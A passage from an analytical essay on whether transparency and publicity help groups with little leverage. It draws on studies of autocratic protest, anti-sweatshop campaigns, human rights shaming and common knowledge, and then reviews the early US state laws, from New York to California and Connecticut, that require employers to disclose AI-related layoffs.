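There is also evidence that transparency can threaten autocrats. In *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* (2015), James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland measured transparency by how much economic data, such as figures on national income and trade, governments made available to international organizations. Autocracies that disclosed more had more mass protests and were more likely to fall because of them.

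Their explanation depends on what people know about each other. Suppose a textile worker in an autocracy has lost half her income. She may blame the government, but she can't tell whether the whole country is in trouble or only her factory. The police can easily arrest her if she protests with 50 colleagues, but they may be unable to stop 50,000 people, and each person in a crowd that size is less likely to go to prison. She therefore wants to know how many others are angry enough to join her.

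When published figures show a national slump, someone who has lost income can infer that people in other towns probably have too, and that they can infer the same about her. This gives her more reason to expect that others would join a protest. If the figures are good, she has reason to think that her problems are local and that few others would protest. In a model of this reasoning, disclosure therefore makes protest more frequent overall and ties it more closely to how well the government is performing.

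This is an important exception to the pessimistic findings because the protesters need neither a fair election nor a sympathetic official, though they must be able to disrupt the country or frighten its rulers. The evidence is less direct than an experiment's, because autocrats decide what to publish and those who publish more may differ in other ways. Bringing down a government also does not guarantee the protesters better treatment, since another autocrat may replace it.

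An autocrat who understands the danger can also stop publishing the figures. One who needs foreign loans may find this costly, because lenders want reliable data. A ruler with a large oil income can probably keep the figures secret more easily.

### How good is the comparison with AI?

Resource states need people more than a fully automated state would. Workers have to drill the wells and repair the pipelines, and soldiers have to be willing to defend the ruler. Oil revenue also depends on foreign buyers, who may have their own demands. Oil can run out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries. Drago and Laine acknowledge these differences and think they make AI more dangerous than oil, because AI could keep improving and, with robots, take over the remaining work.

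If they are right, transparency's failures in resource states are more informative than its successes. A scheme that fails while rulers still need workers, soldiers and foreign buyers is unlikely to do better once rulers need none of them. But if a scheme succeeds in an oil state, it might be because of one of those needs, and the scheme might stop working if AI removed that need.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken the threat of revolt. The textile worker could still learn from economic figures that millions of others were angry, but the rulers might have nothing to fear from their protests. This is a forecast, and AI might also help protesters to organize. Even so, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland's result depends on rulers having reason to fear protest.

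In other ways, the comparison is probably too gloomy, at least for today's democracies. Many resource states never had strong democratic institutions to lose, but when Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and an active press. It put its oil income into a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic countries did not.

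About 70 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most adults work and pay taxes. Norway's success therefore doesn't show that democracy can survive when citizens have no economic leverage. No country has yet combined strong elections with a government that needs almost nothing from its voters besides their votes.

Oil states often own the oil or control the company that pumps it, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. A government that relied on a few of these companies for most of its taxes would depend on them, and they could use that to ask for favors. Voters would then have good reason to want an EITI-style account of what each company pays. They would also need to know what each company gets in return, which is harder to check against bank records.

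## Can publicity bring in outside allies or help people act together?

Many governments seem to have joined the EITI to please foreign donors and investors, whose money they needed. So a group that can't pressure its own government or employer may still get help if news of its situation reaches someone who can. Publicity might also help the group's members act at the same time, when none could achieve anything alone.

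### The boomerang

Third-party pressure means sanctions that outsiders impose on a weak group's behalf, using their own leverage. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of it in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes their "boomerang" theory. When their government blocks them, local activists ask an international campaign group for help. That group persuades foreign governments or international institutions to press the activists' government, so the complaint returns from abroad with more force behind it.

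One of Keck and Sikkink's cases is Argentina in the late 1970s. Relatives of people abducted by the military government gave evidence to human rights groups abroad. The United States cut military aid, and in 1978 it held back financing for a large export deal until Argentina agreed to let international investigators visit. Abductions fell around the same time. But the generals had already killed many of the opponents they were looking for, so it is hard to know how much the pressure contributed.

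The Argentine families already knew what had happened. They needed publicity to reach people elsewhere, and those people had their own priorities. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that run in the opposite direction, in which an international group that can't get a policy changed starts the campaign and then brings in local partners. Such a campaign may still help local people, but they have less say over its demands.

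### An investment fund in Russia

Around 2000, small shareholders in Russian companies had little protection. A controlling owner could issue new shares to himself at a low price, leaving everyone else with a smaller part of the company. The investment fund Hermitage, which owned stakes in several large companies, responded by taking stories of such dealings to British and American newspapers.

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied abuses of this kind between 1999 and 2002. They found that the fund's lobbying increased coverage in the Anglo-American press, and that this coverage made a company more likely to reverse the abuse. Newspapers might have preferred stories about abuses that companies were about to reverse anyway, so the researchers used the shares the fund already owned at the start of the period to estimate the effect of coverage.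 Those holdings affected which abuses the fund publicized later, but probably not how easy each one was to reverse.

"The Corporate Governance Role of the Media: Evidence from Russia" suggests that the coverage worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing Russian regulators to act. Companies that hoped to raise money in London or New York had reason to care what people there read about them. This is good evidence that foreign publicity can succeed where local complaints fail, but the people it helped were investors, including Hermitage, a fund with the money and contacts to get a story into the newspapers. Their success also depended on the Russian government's tolerance, and in 2005 it refused to let Hermitage's founder, Bill Browder, back into the country.

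### Sweatshops in Indonesia

Indonesian factory workers were much poorer than Hermitage's clients. In the 1990s, campaigners in rich countries accused Nike and other brands of buying from factories with low pay and bad conditions, and newspaper coverage of sweatshops increased several times over. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) uses Indonesia's annual survey of manufacturers to examine what happened to workers' pay.

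Harrison and Scorse had to separate the effect of the activists' campaigns from the effect of pressure by the US government. After complaints about workers' rights, it threatened to withdraw tariff privileges that covered nearly a quarter of Indonesia's exports to the United States. Indonesia responded by raising its minimum wage, which doubled in real terms. The increase applied to all manufacturers, but the activists concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear, so Harrison and Scorse compared these industries with others before and after the campaigns.

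Between 1990 and 1996, unskilled workers' real wages rose by 10 to 20 percent more at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries than at similar plants in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for productivity, output and workers' education. Skilled workers in the same industries got no comparable increase, which suggests that a boom in shoes and clothes does not fully explain the difference. The plants did not offset the higher wages by cutting other benefits.

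Textile, clothing and footwear workers at Indonesian-owned plants that sold only within Indonesia gained nothing from the campaigns. Their wages rose by about 7 percentage points less than those of unskilled workers at similar plants in other industries. They did much the same work as the workers who benefited, but foreign consumers weren't buying what they made.

Harrison and Scorse explain the employers' response with a model in which a factory weighs the cost of higher wages against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. The official fine for paying less than the minimum wage was about $50, and roughly half of plants paid their production workers less than the minimum on average. Publicity could add a much larger penalty. Suppose a factory with 500 workers would have to pay each of them an extra $100 a year, or $50,000 in total. The $50 fine would be too small to justify that expense.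 But if a scandal had a 10 percent chance of costing the factory a contract worth $1 million in profit, the expected loss would be $100,000, twice the cost of the raise.

According to the 2004 paper, the increase in the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points, whereas the campaigns did not reduce it. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but the surviving ones hired enough people to offset the losses. The published version, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (2010), also finds large wage gains and no significant effect on employment, although investment and profits fell and smaller plants were more likely to close. Some workers may still have lost out, since a woman whose factory closed in one city may not have been able to take a job in another.

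The study does not measure what each employer feared. Pay in the targeted industries had also been unusually low, so it might have caught up somewhat anyway. The study is still the best evidence described here that outsiders can get an employer to pay more to people with little power. But the brands depended on Western customers and still needed workers to sew their shoes.

### Naming and shaming governments

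A government that tortures its opponents has more at stake than a shoe company, and foreigners often have less to withhold from it. Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 to see what happened after Amnesty International, Western news magazines or the United Nations publicly condemned a government's human rights record. She looked separately at political terror (including killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) and at abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections.

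Government terror rarely fell after the criticism, and sometimes it rose. When Amnesty, the press and the UN all criticized a country, torture and disappearances tended to be slightly more common the following year. In Hafner-Burton's main estimates, going from the least Amnesty publicity in the data to the most raises the next year's terror score by only about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 8. Political rights tended to improve, but this result is not very firm either. It is statistically insignificant in the main estimates and clearest three years after the criticism. Democracies responded no better than other countries.

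She offers two explanations for the difference. A president may sincerely want to reform but find it easier to pass an election law than to control police officers and militias in distant provinces. Other rulers make a visible concession and use violence to cancel its effect. In the 1990s, for example, Nigeria's military ruler Sani Abacha held local elections while his forces terrorized people to keep them away from the polls. He answered foreign criticism with a video and a book called *Not in Our Character*.

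In 1995, Abacha hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others who had campaigned against the damage oil companies were doing in the Niger Delta. Human rights groups asked Western governments to punish the regime and consumers to put pressure on the oil companies. Abacha's critics had plenty of foreign sympathy, and Western countries restricted visas and arms sales. But they kept buying Nigerian oil, which provided the income Abacha needed most.

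The worst abuses also don't always get the most attention. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror, but only three of them were among the ten countries Amnesty campaigned on most intensively, which also included the United States and the United Kingdom. Earlier research cited by Hafner-Burton found that Amnesty reported more on powerful countries and on abuses in which Western governments were complicit. That may be a sensible use of its resources, since its readers can influence their own governments, but it leaves people in less prominent countries with fewer allies.

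None of this proves that publicity causes torture. Hafner-Burton warns that a condemned government may use more terror than before but less than it would have used without the criticism. Campaigners may also speak up just as a crisis is getting worse.

Studying only governments that critics have condemned could also miss the benefits of publicity. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that the threat of condemnation does the most to prevent repression. Where journalists and activists monitor abuses closely, officials know that others will probably hear about them. A government that behaves well for this reason isn't condemned, so these studies would leave it out. The argument is reasonable, though countries with many free journalists also differ from others in ways that protect people.

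Other research finds gains under particular conditions. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* argues that criticism from human rights groups can change how states behave, partly because the groups support domestic activists and involve other governments. Schoner (2023) found that after UN bodies ruled in favor of individual victims, repressive governments immediately reduced the most severe physical abuses, but the improvement did not last.

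Snyder (2019), a political scientist, thinks the evidence that shaming works is mixed and the theory behind it is even weaker. One danger is that a government can present foreign criticism as an insult to the nation. In 2014, US senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. According to Public Seminar, some people in China suggested putting the American embassy in Beijing on "Snowden Street." This exchange seems unlikely to have helped Liu.

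### What publicity has done for farm animals

Farm animals have no leverage. Hens can't strike, vote or boycott a company, and they can't use the information on an egg label. Any improvement in their lives depends on what people buy and which laws people pass.

In 2008, the Humane Society of the United States released undercover footage of workers at a California slaughterhouse using forklifts and electric prods to make sick cows stand up. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, then the largest beef recall in American history, and the plant closed. The federal government later banned the slaughter of adult cattle that can't walk. Sympathy for the cows was only part of the reason, because a cow that can't stand may have mad cow disease and the plant had supplied school lunches.

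Later that year, about 63 percent of California voters approved a law giving hens, pigs and calves enough room to turn around and stretch. At the time, most of the eggs Californians bought came from caged hens. In 2018, voters went further and banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. People seem to have been more willing to vote for better treatment than to pay extra for it on their own. One reason may be that a law makes everyone pay and helps millions of hens, while a single shopper who buys the more expensive eggs helps only a few.

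The effect of labels is less certain. Since 2004, European Union rules have required a code on most eggs that tells shoppers how the farm kept its hens, and by the early 2020s more than half of the EU's laying hens lived outside cages. But the EU had already decided in 1999 to ban the barest cages from 2012, and many supermarkets stopped selling eggs from caged hens, so shoppers reading the codes account for only part of the change. In the United States, the agricultural economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk (2011) found that media attention to animal welfare only slightly reduced demand for pork and poultry.

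Farming interests responded partly by trying to stop the investigations. Several US states passed laws against undercover filming on farms, and federal courts later struck some of these down.

Third-party pressure can therefore help a group that has nothing to bargain with. But the allies decided how much help to give, and they mostly gave help that required little sacrifice. Many hens now have more space, but Americans still eat around nine billion chickens a year. If people lost all their leverage, outsiders might likewise be willing to protect them from obvious cruelty but much less willing to give up income or power for them.

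### Common knowledge

Publicity can also help members of a group act together without outside allies. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe argues that people need common knowledge whenever each of them wants to act only if others will, as when they decide whether to join a protest or buy an unfamiliar kind of computer. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Apple introduced the Macintosh with an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl, when each viewer knew that millions of others were watching.

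Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers and its owner secretly plans to cut their pay. Some workers would strike on their own, but most would strike only if they expected enough others to join them.

| Number of workers | Others who must strike before they will |
|---|---|
| 10 | None |
| 30 | At least 10 |
| 40 | At least 40 |
| 20 | They will never strike |

Someone leaks the plan by leaving a copy in every locker overnight, and each worker has to decide by morning. The first 10 will strike. The next 30 would join if they knew those 10 had seen the plan. But each of them found it alone and can't tell who else did, so they stay at work, and the remaining workers do too.

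Now suppose someone reads the plan aloud at a meeting of the whole staff. The 30 can see that the 10 have heard it, so the 30 will strike. The 40 know that the 30 know the 10 have heard, so they expect 40 people to strike and decide to join. In total, 80 people now strike, although nobody at the meeting learned anything about the pay cut that wasn't already in the lockers.

The example assumes that workers know each other's attitudes well, which is rarely true in a large company. The result is also fragile, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed with similar examples in 1978. If one of the first 10 workers is on holiday, only 9 are certain to strike, the next 30 stay at work, and the strike shrinks from 80 people to 9.

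Common knowledge may be one reason posters and loudspeaker announcements helped in the Indonesian rice experiment. The form of a disclosure may matter for the same reason. A notice on a factory wall could help people coordinate more than the same words in a private email.

### Does it bring people out to protest?

The clearest evidence on coordination comes from Russia. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova, studies the protests that followed the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. Simply comparing cities would prove little, because those with many social media users may also have had more young or discontented people. The paper instead uses chance differences in the early spread of VK, Russia's largest social network. VK's founder had studied at Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly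 students there. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in the same years as the founder got more early users, while cities that had sent students a few years earlier or later did not.

A 10 percent increase in the share of people using the social network VK raised the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK seems to have done this by making protests easier to organize, rather than by turning people against the government. Support for the government was higher where more people used VK, and there were fewer protests in cities where users were split between VK and Facebook. But the protesters did not get the new election they demanded, and within a year the government had sharply raised the fines for taking part in unauthorized protests.

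A later experiment in Hong Kong casts doubt on part of Chwe's account. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) asked university students whether they planned to join an annual pro-democracy march and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random selection of them how many of their fellow students planned to go. Students became less likely to go if they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that fewer did.

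These students seem to have reasoned that a well-attended march did not need them. The march was legal and, at the time, fairly safe, so they did not need a large crowd for protection, as a striker or a protester in a harsher autocracy might. Learning that others will take part probably encourages people most when acting alone is dangerous or useless, but it can discourage them when they think others will do the work.

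News of a successful protest can inspire protests elsewhere that meet a violent response. In 1998, Nigerians crowded into bars to watch mass demonstrations bring down Indonesia's President Suharto. When Nigerians protested too, their own government's forces shot at them. Hafner-Burton cites *The Economist*'s view that the coverage had encouraged the Nigerian protests.

### If many groups weaken at once

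Coordination multiplies the leverage people already have. Suppose the warehouse needs 60 workers to send out parcels. If 80 strike, only 20 are left at work, so the parcels stop and the owner has good reason to cancel the pay cut. If the owner then installs machines and needs only 15 workers, the 20 who never strike are enough to keep the warehouse open. Even if the other 80 all went on strike together, they would have little effect unless they blocked the gates.

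Publicity might discourage workers from striking. If the owner announced that machines could do most of the work, each worker would learn that a strike would probably fail, and that the others knew this too. They might then never begin a strike that could have succeeded because the owner was ignorant or too cautious.

Third-party pressure has a similar weakness. Shoppers could help Indonesian workers because the shoppers had wages to spend. If AI reduced the incomes of both factory workers and the people who buy their shoes, each group would have less economic power to help the other. In the earlier example, four customer groups that each made up 20 percent of sales could together make the company's practice unprofitable, but they would fail if each group's share dropped to 5 percent.

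Groups are unlikely to lose leverage all at once, so those that still have it may be able to help those that are losing it. Young programmers may lose bargaining power years before nurses or electricians do. Nurses who expect to be next have a reason to support the programmers while a nurses' strike is still effective, and publishing how much work organizations have handed to AI could make that reason clearer. But nurses also benefit from cheaper software in the meantime, which gives them a reason not to help. Western shoppers had a similar conflict of interest over cheap shoes, and some of them still sided with the workers who made them.

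Investors and the governments of powerful countries would probably keep their leverage longest, because they control capital and access to markets. Hermitage used its influence to defend shareholders, but an investor in a company that replaces its staff with AI usually profits from the change. The staff would therefore need allies with some other reason to care about them.

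## What have laws on disclosing AI-driven layoffs produced?

Some American states now require employers to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. These rules are among the first to make public any part of how employers delegate work to AI, so they are an early test of whether employers will disclose it and whether anyone can use the information. New York has the longest record, and almost every employer there has left the automation box on the disclosure form blank.

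### The New York checkbox

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York would use its WARN notices to learn how often people lose their jobs to AI. Federal law requires notice of a mass layoff but not a reason for it. New York already asked employers for more information, and its rules cover smaller layoffs. An employer with at least 50 staff generally has to give 90 days' notice before laying off 25 or more people who make up a third of the workforce at one site. Roberta Reardon, the state's labor commissioner, told Bloomberg Law that the answers would help the state advise workers on new skills, but acknowledged that an AI-related layoff would be hard to define (*AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*, 2025).

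Since March 2025, New York's WARN form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation." An employer that ticks it has to name the technology, such as AI or robotics. After nearly a year, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices affecting nearly 28,300 employees, and none had ticked the box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reported the same result on February 11 and listed Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the employers that filed.

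This result is out of date, though journalists and lawyers still repeat it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) report in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that the state labor department told them one company had ticked the box by late May 2026. The company, the coffee brand Nespresso, was laying off 46 people, or about 0.2 percent of the roughly 25,000 workers they count for the period. Singla (2026) reports in *Premium Coffee Machine Maker Nespresso to Lay Off 46* that Nespresso filed a notice on January 13 for 46 layoffs in Manhattan. If this is the same notice, either the February counts missed it or the company changed its answer later.

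Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer, had told Bloomberg Law that the new question would put public pressure on employers to retrain people instead of dismissing them. It is hard to see how the checkbox could have done this, because workers, customers and journalists can't respond to an employer's use of automation if the employer doesn't report it.

### Why is the national count so different?

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of the total. They cited it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

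This count and New York's measure different things. Challenger counts planned cuts across the whole country. Companies may later reduce some of these cuts or make them by not replacing people who leave. A WARN notice is a legal document about a particular layoff, and New York requires one only for layoffs above a certain size. Challenger also accepts each employer's explanation as given. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count is not an independent measure of what caused the cuts.

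A few large announcements can probably change the total a great deal. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026). The published totals imply fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October combined, and almost 21,000 for November.

The periods differ too. New York started counting in March 2025, when employers cited AI less often. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German summary of Challenger's figures, gives a total of 1,170,821 announced cuts for the first eleven months of 2025, so AI accounted for slightly less than 5 percent of them. If New York employers had attributed the same share of their 25,000 layoffs to automation, they would have reported nearly 1,200 such job losses instead of 46. At the 2026 share of 21 percent, they would have reported more than 5,000.

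This comparison is rough, because New York has a different mix of industries and technology companies make many of the announcements that mention AI. But even the lower estimate is about 25 times the reported number, so differences in coverage are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Do employers hide AI's role or exaggerate it?

An employer has little to gain by telling the state that software replaced its staff. Ticking the box could bring bad press or questions from a union, and leaving it blank has so far carried little obvious risk. But investors may welcome the same news as a sign that the company is becoming more efficient.

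Fortune (2024) described how companies tried to satisfy both audiences. The chief executive of the delivery company UPS said new technologies, including AI, had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history, but a spokesperson later said AI was not replacing workers. More recently, the software company Oracle told investors in its annual report that adopting AI "has resulted" in reductions to its workforce, which had shrunk by about 21,000 people in a year.

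Amazon did not tick the box on its layoff notices in New York, although the NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated* quotes its chief executive as expecting generative AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years." His statement was a forecast, so it doesn't prove that any of the notices were false, but it does show why people who read both might be suspicious.

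Employers may also exaggerate AI's role in public, a practice critics call AI washing. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, examined several layoffs in the software industry. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. A data scientist who left the company said she had seen very limited productivity gains.

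Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April and cited AI as the main reason. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and 150 of the lost jobs were in various roles in Snap's augmented reality division. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI had been the main cause, the cuts would have fallen on programmers and similar workers throughout the company. In a third case, journalists linked 3,000 job cuts at the software company Intuit to its new deals with AI companies, but the chief executive said AI had nothing to do with the cuts.

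These cases involve only one industry, and Narayanan and Kapoor were already skeptical that AI would cause mass layoffs. They also cite surveys that cover more of the economy. In one, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. But a manager can emphasize a genuine cause, so these managers weren't necessarily lying.

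In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent said their organizations had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent said they had made large cuts because of AI they had already introduced. Many companies that announce AI layoffs may therefore be honest about what they expect but still mislead people about what their software can do.

The same employer could exaggerate AI's role in layoffs in public and hide it from the state. Suppose a company lays off 100 people and software has taken over the work of 20 of them. It might tell investors that AI made all 100 cuts possible, and leave the box for AI blank on the state's form. Readers couldn't work out the correct number from either statement.

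### What counts as an AI layoff?

Some employers may have left the box blank because they didn't know how to answer. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) explains that New York never changed the underlying law, so employers may not know whether they have to answer the question. They may also be unsure what "technological innovation or automation" includes, and whether it has to be the only cause of a layoff, according to the article. However, the lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the checkbox mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. Sources also describe the form differently. National Law Review describes a question about whether automation contributed to a layoff, while Government Technology describes AI as one of the reasons an employer can choose.

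Suppose an insurer lays off 60 claims clerks because it is losing customers and expects software to process the remaining claims next year. The insurer should probably say yes if asked whether automation contributed to the layoffs, but a manager asked for the main reason could honestly blame the lost customers.

It is also possible that AI has caused very few mass layoffs in New York. When the New York Fed surveyed businesses in the region, very few reported laying people off because of AI, though some were hiring less. A Gallup poll published in June 2026 found that only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for losing their jobs. Gallup noted that this figure might miss indirect effects, and workers don't always know why their employer laid them off.

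The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also suggest that employers have cut hiring more than they have laid people off. An employer that decides not to hire ten graduates has no one to notify, so WARN notices would miss much of AI's effect on young workers even if every employer filled them out honestly.

Still, the New York result seems too low. The checkbox covers every kind of automation, not only AI, and 162 employers filed hundreds of notices, so it would be surprising if technology had contributed to only one of those layoffs. Most likely, AI directly caused few of them, and employers interpreted the question narrowly when it did. A better test would be to compare what a company told the state about a layoff with what it told its investors, and then ask the dismissed workers who or what now does their jobs. New York's labor department often contacts employers that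 file notices, and one lawyer suggested to Bloomberg Law that the department could interview affected employees.

### What do the newer measures require?

California and Connecticut have since passed laws with more specific requirements. New York's legislature has passed a broader reporting bill, and Congress is considering one of its own.

| Measure | What employers disclose | Who gets the information | Penalty |
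|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | Layoffs due substantially to AI or other automation, the tasks involved and the type of technology | Affected workers, state and local officials; the public gets summaries | Existing penalties for missing notices: back pay and up to $500 a day |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI or another technological change | State labor department | No specific fine described for this disclosure |
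| New York AI Labor Information Act (awaiting signature in August 2026) | Annual estimates of jobs and hours lost or gained and positions left unfilled because of AI | State labor department; the public gets combined figures | Up to $500 a day for failing to report |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (bill) | Quarterly reports of layoffs and other effects of AI on jobs | US Department of Labor; Congress and the public get a report | None in the sponsors' summary |

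California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. When AI or other automation causes layoffs "in whole or in substantial part," the law requires employers to state at the top of the notice that it is for a technology displacement. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review (2026), although Giella gives July 2027. New California laws usually take effect on January 1, so a July start would need a special provision.

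A California notice could be more useful to workers than New York's checkbox because it has to list the tasks the employer will automate. Union members could compare the list with what happens after the layoff. But the employer decides whether automation was a substantial cause, and if it decides it wasn't, it can send an ordinary notice. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that SB 951 leaves the existing penalties unchanged. Those penalties are better suited to an employer that gives no notice than to one that gives notice on time but misstates the reason.

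National Law Review advises California employers to keep the reasons in their layoff notices consistent with what they say elsewhere. A company that boasts to investors about replacing staff with AI might therefore find it harder to deny this in a notice. But it could also say less to investors, and the public would then learn less than before.

Connecticut's rule, which took effect on October 1, 2026, is harder to avoid because every employer whose layoff triggers a federal WARN notice must tell the state whether technology was involved. From October 2027, the same act will also require employers to tell workers and job applicants when software substantially influences decisions about them. Only the attorney general can enforce this second requirement, so workers can't sue over a missing notice, according to National Law Review's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace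 AI* (2026). The article mentions no separate fine for giving a false reason for a layoff.

The New York bill would reveal more about hiring by requiring publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to estimate how many positions they left unfilled because of AI, as well as how many people they displaced. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026. Hochul had not signed it as of August 27 and has until the end of the year to decide.

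The state would publish only combined figures for industries, regions and sizes of business, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). Legislators could use these figures to plan retraining, but customers couldn't use them to identify and boycott companies that replace staff with AI. Businesses would face no penalty for the displacement itself, but failing to report it could cost them up to about $182,500 a year, which would matter to a business with 60 employees but not to a large bank.

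The federal bill is further from becoming law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in November 2025, and it was referred to a Senate committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). Members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026.

### Published audits of hiring tools

New York City's experience suggests that detailed requirements don't guarantee disclosure either. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion to get an independent audit every year for bias by sex, race or ethnicity. Employers also have to post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. Each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500.

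For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not all have broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. People looking at a company's website can't tell whether the company is exempt or ignoring the law. An employer with a bad audit might also prefer a small fine to publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in a discrimination lawsuit.

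In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The city department responsible relied largely on complaints but had received only two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Applicants can't easily complain about software if they don't know an employer used it, so enforcement that relies on complaints will probably miss most violations.

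### Should data come before policy?

Supporters of the reporting bills argue that lawmakers can't choose sensible policies until they know what AI is doing to jobs. "Good policy starts with good data," Senator Mark Warner said in his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). In the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), Michelle Hinchey, the state senator who wrote the New York bill, and her allies say that annual figures would show where the state should invest in education and retraining.

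Unions helped get these measures through. California's labor federation sponsored SB 951, and labor leaders from the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters have urged Hochul to sign the New York bill. Organized workers therefore still have enough political influence to win disclosure laws, even if not enough to stop the layoffs.

Some critics doubt that employers can supply good data. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them directly, so an employer may not know how many of its later job cuts to attribute to the software. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns that adding up employers' inconsistent answers could mislead lawmakers, and suggests getting information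 about AI use from AI companies instead.

California has also announced a public tracker based on claims for unemployment benefits. It doesn't rely on what employers choose to admit, but a rise in claims among programmers wouldn't by itself show that AI had replaced them. The tracker would also miss many graduates who have never had a job, since they usually can't claim these benefits.

Another objection is that reports can take the place of remedies, and the history of Hinchey's bill partly supports this. Her 2025 version would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI and used the money to help with the consequences. She says she removed the tax because she and her colleagues weren't clear enough about where the money should go. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked on the revisions, considered the removal essential because he thinks companies shouldn't pay a penalty for becoming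 more productive. The bill then passed without any help for people who lose their jobs.

Another bill introduced in New York in 2026, the Automation Displacement Protection Act, would do more for affected workers by giving them a 90-day transition with continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. Paying 100 people $1,000 a week for 90 days would cost an employer about $1.3 million. Willful violations could bring penalties of up to $10,000 a day, and violators could lose state grants and tax incentives for five years. An employer might change its plans to avoid these costs, but would have little reason to do so if it only had to file a report.

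Reporting may still have been the most legislators could pass, since an earlier "robot tax" bill in New York had also made little progress. Good figures could strengthen the case for a remedy later, as the Toxics Release Inventory did for pollution controls. But Hinchey's tax failed partly because its supporters hadn't settled how to spend the money, and a better count of lost jobs would solve only part of that problem.

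Layoff records can help workers more directly when the law also entitles them to money. In August 2026, the Teamsters union and its allies published a report on Amazon's delivery contractors in New York, many of which have no other customer (Teamsters, 2026). They claim that Amazon has closed 35 of these contractors since 2018, that most of the drivers never received the required notice, and that Amazon may owe as much as $11 million in back wages. The union has asked the state to investigate whether Amazon controls the contractors closely enough to be responsible. If the state finds that it does, drivers could recover wages even though Amazon no longer needs their work.

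## Does disclosing AI use work when the audience still has leverage?

Laid-off delivery drivers may have no leverage over Amazon beyond a legal claim, but many unions, investors, customers and voters can still influence how organizations use AI. If disclosure can limit delegation to AI at all, it should do so now, while these groups can still respond.

### A transparency law that became a job-protection law

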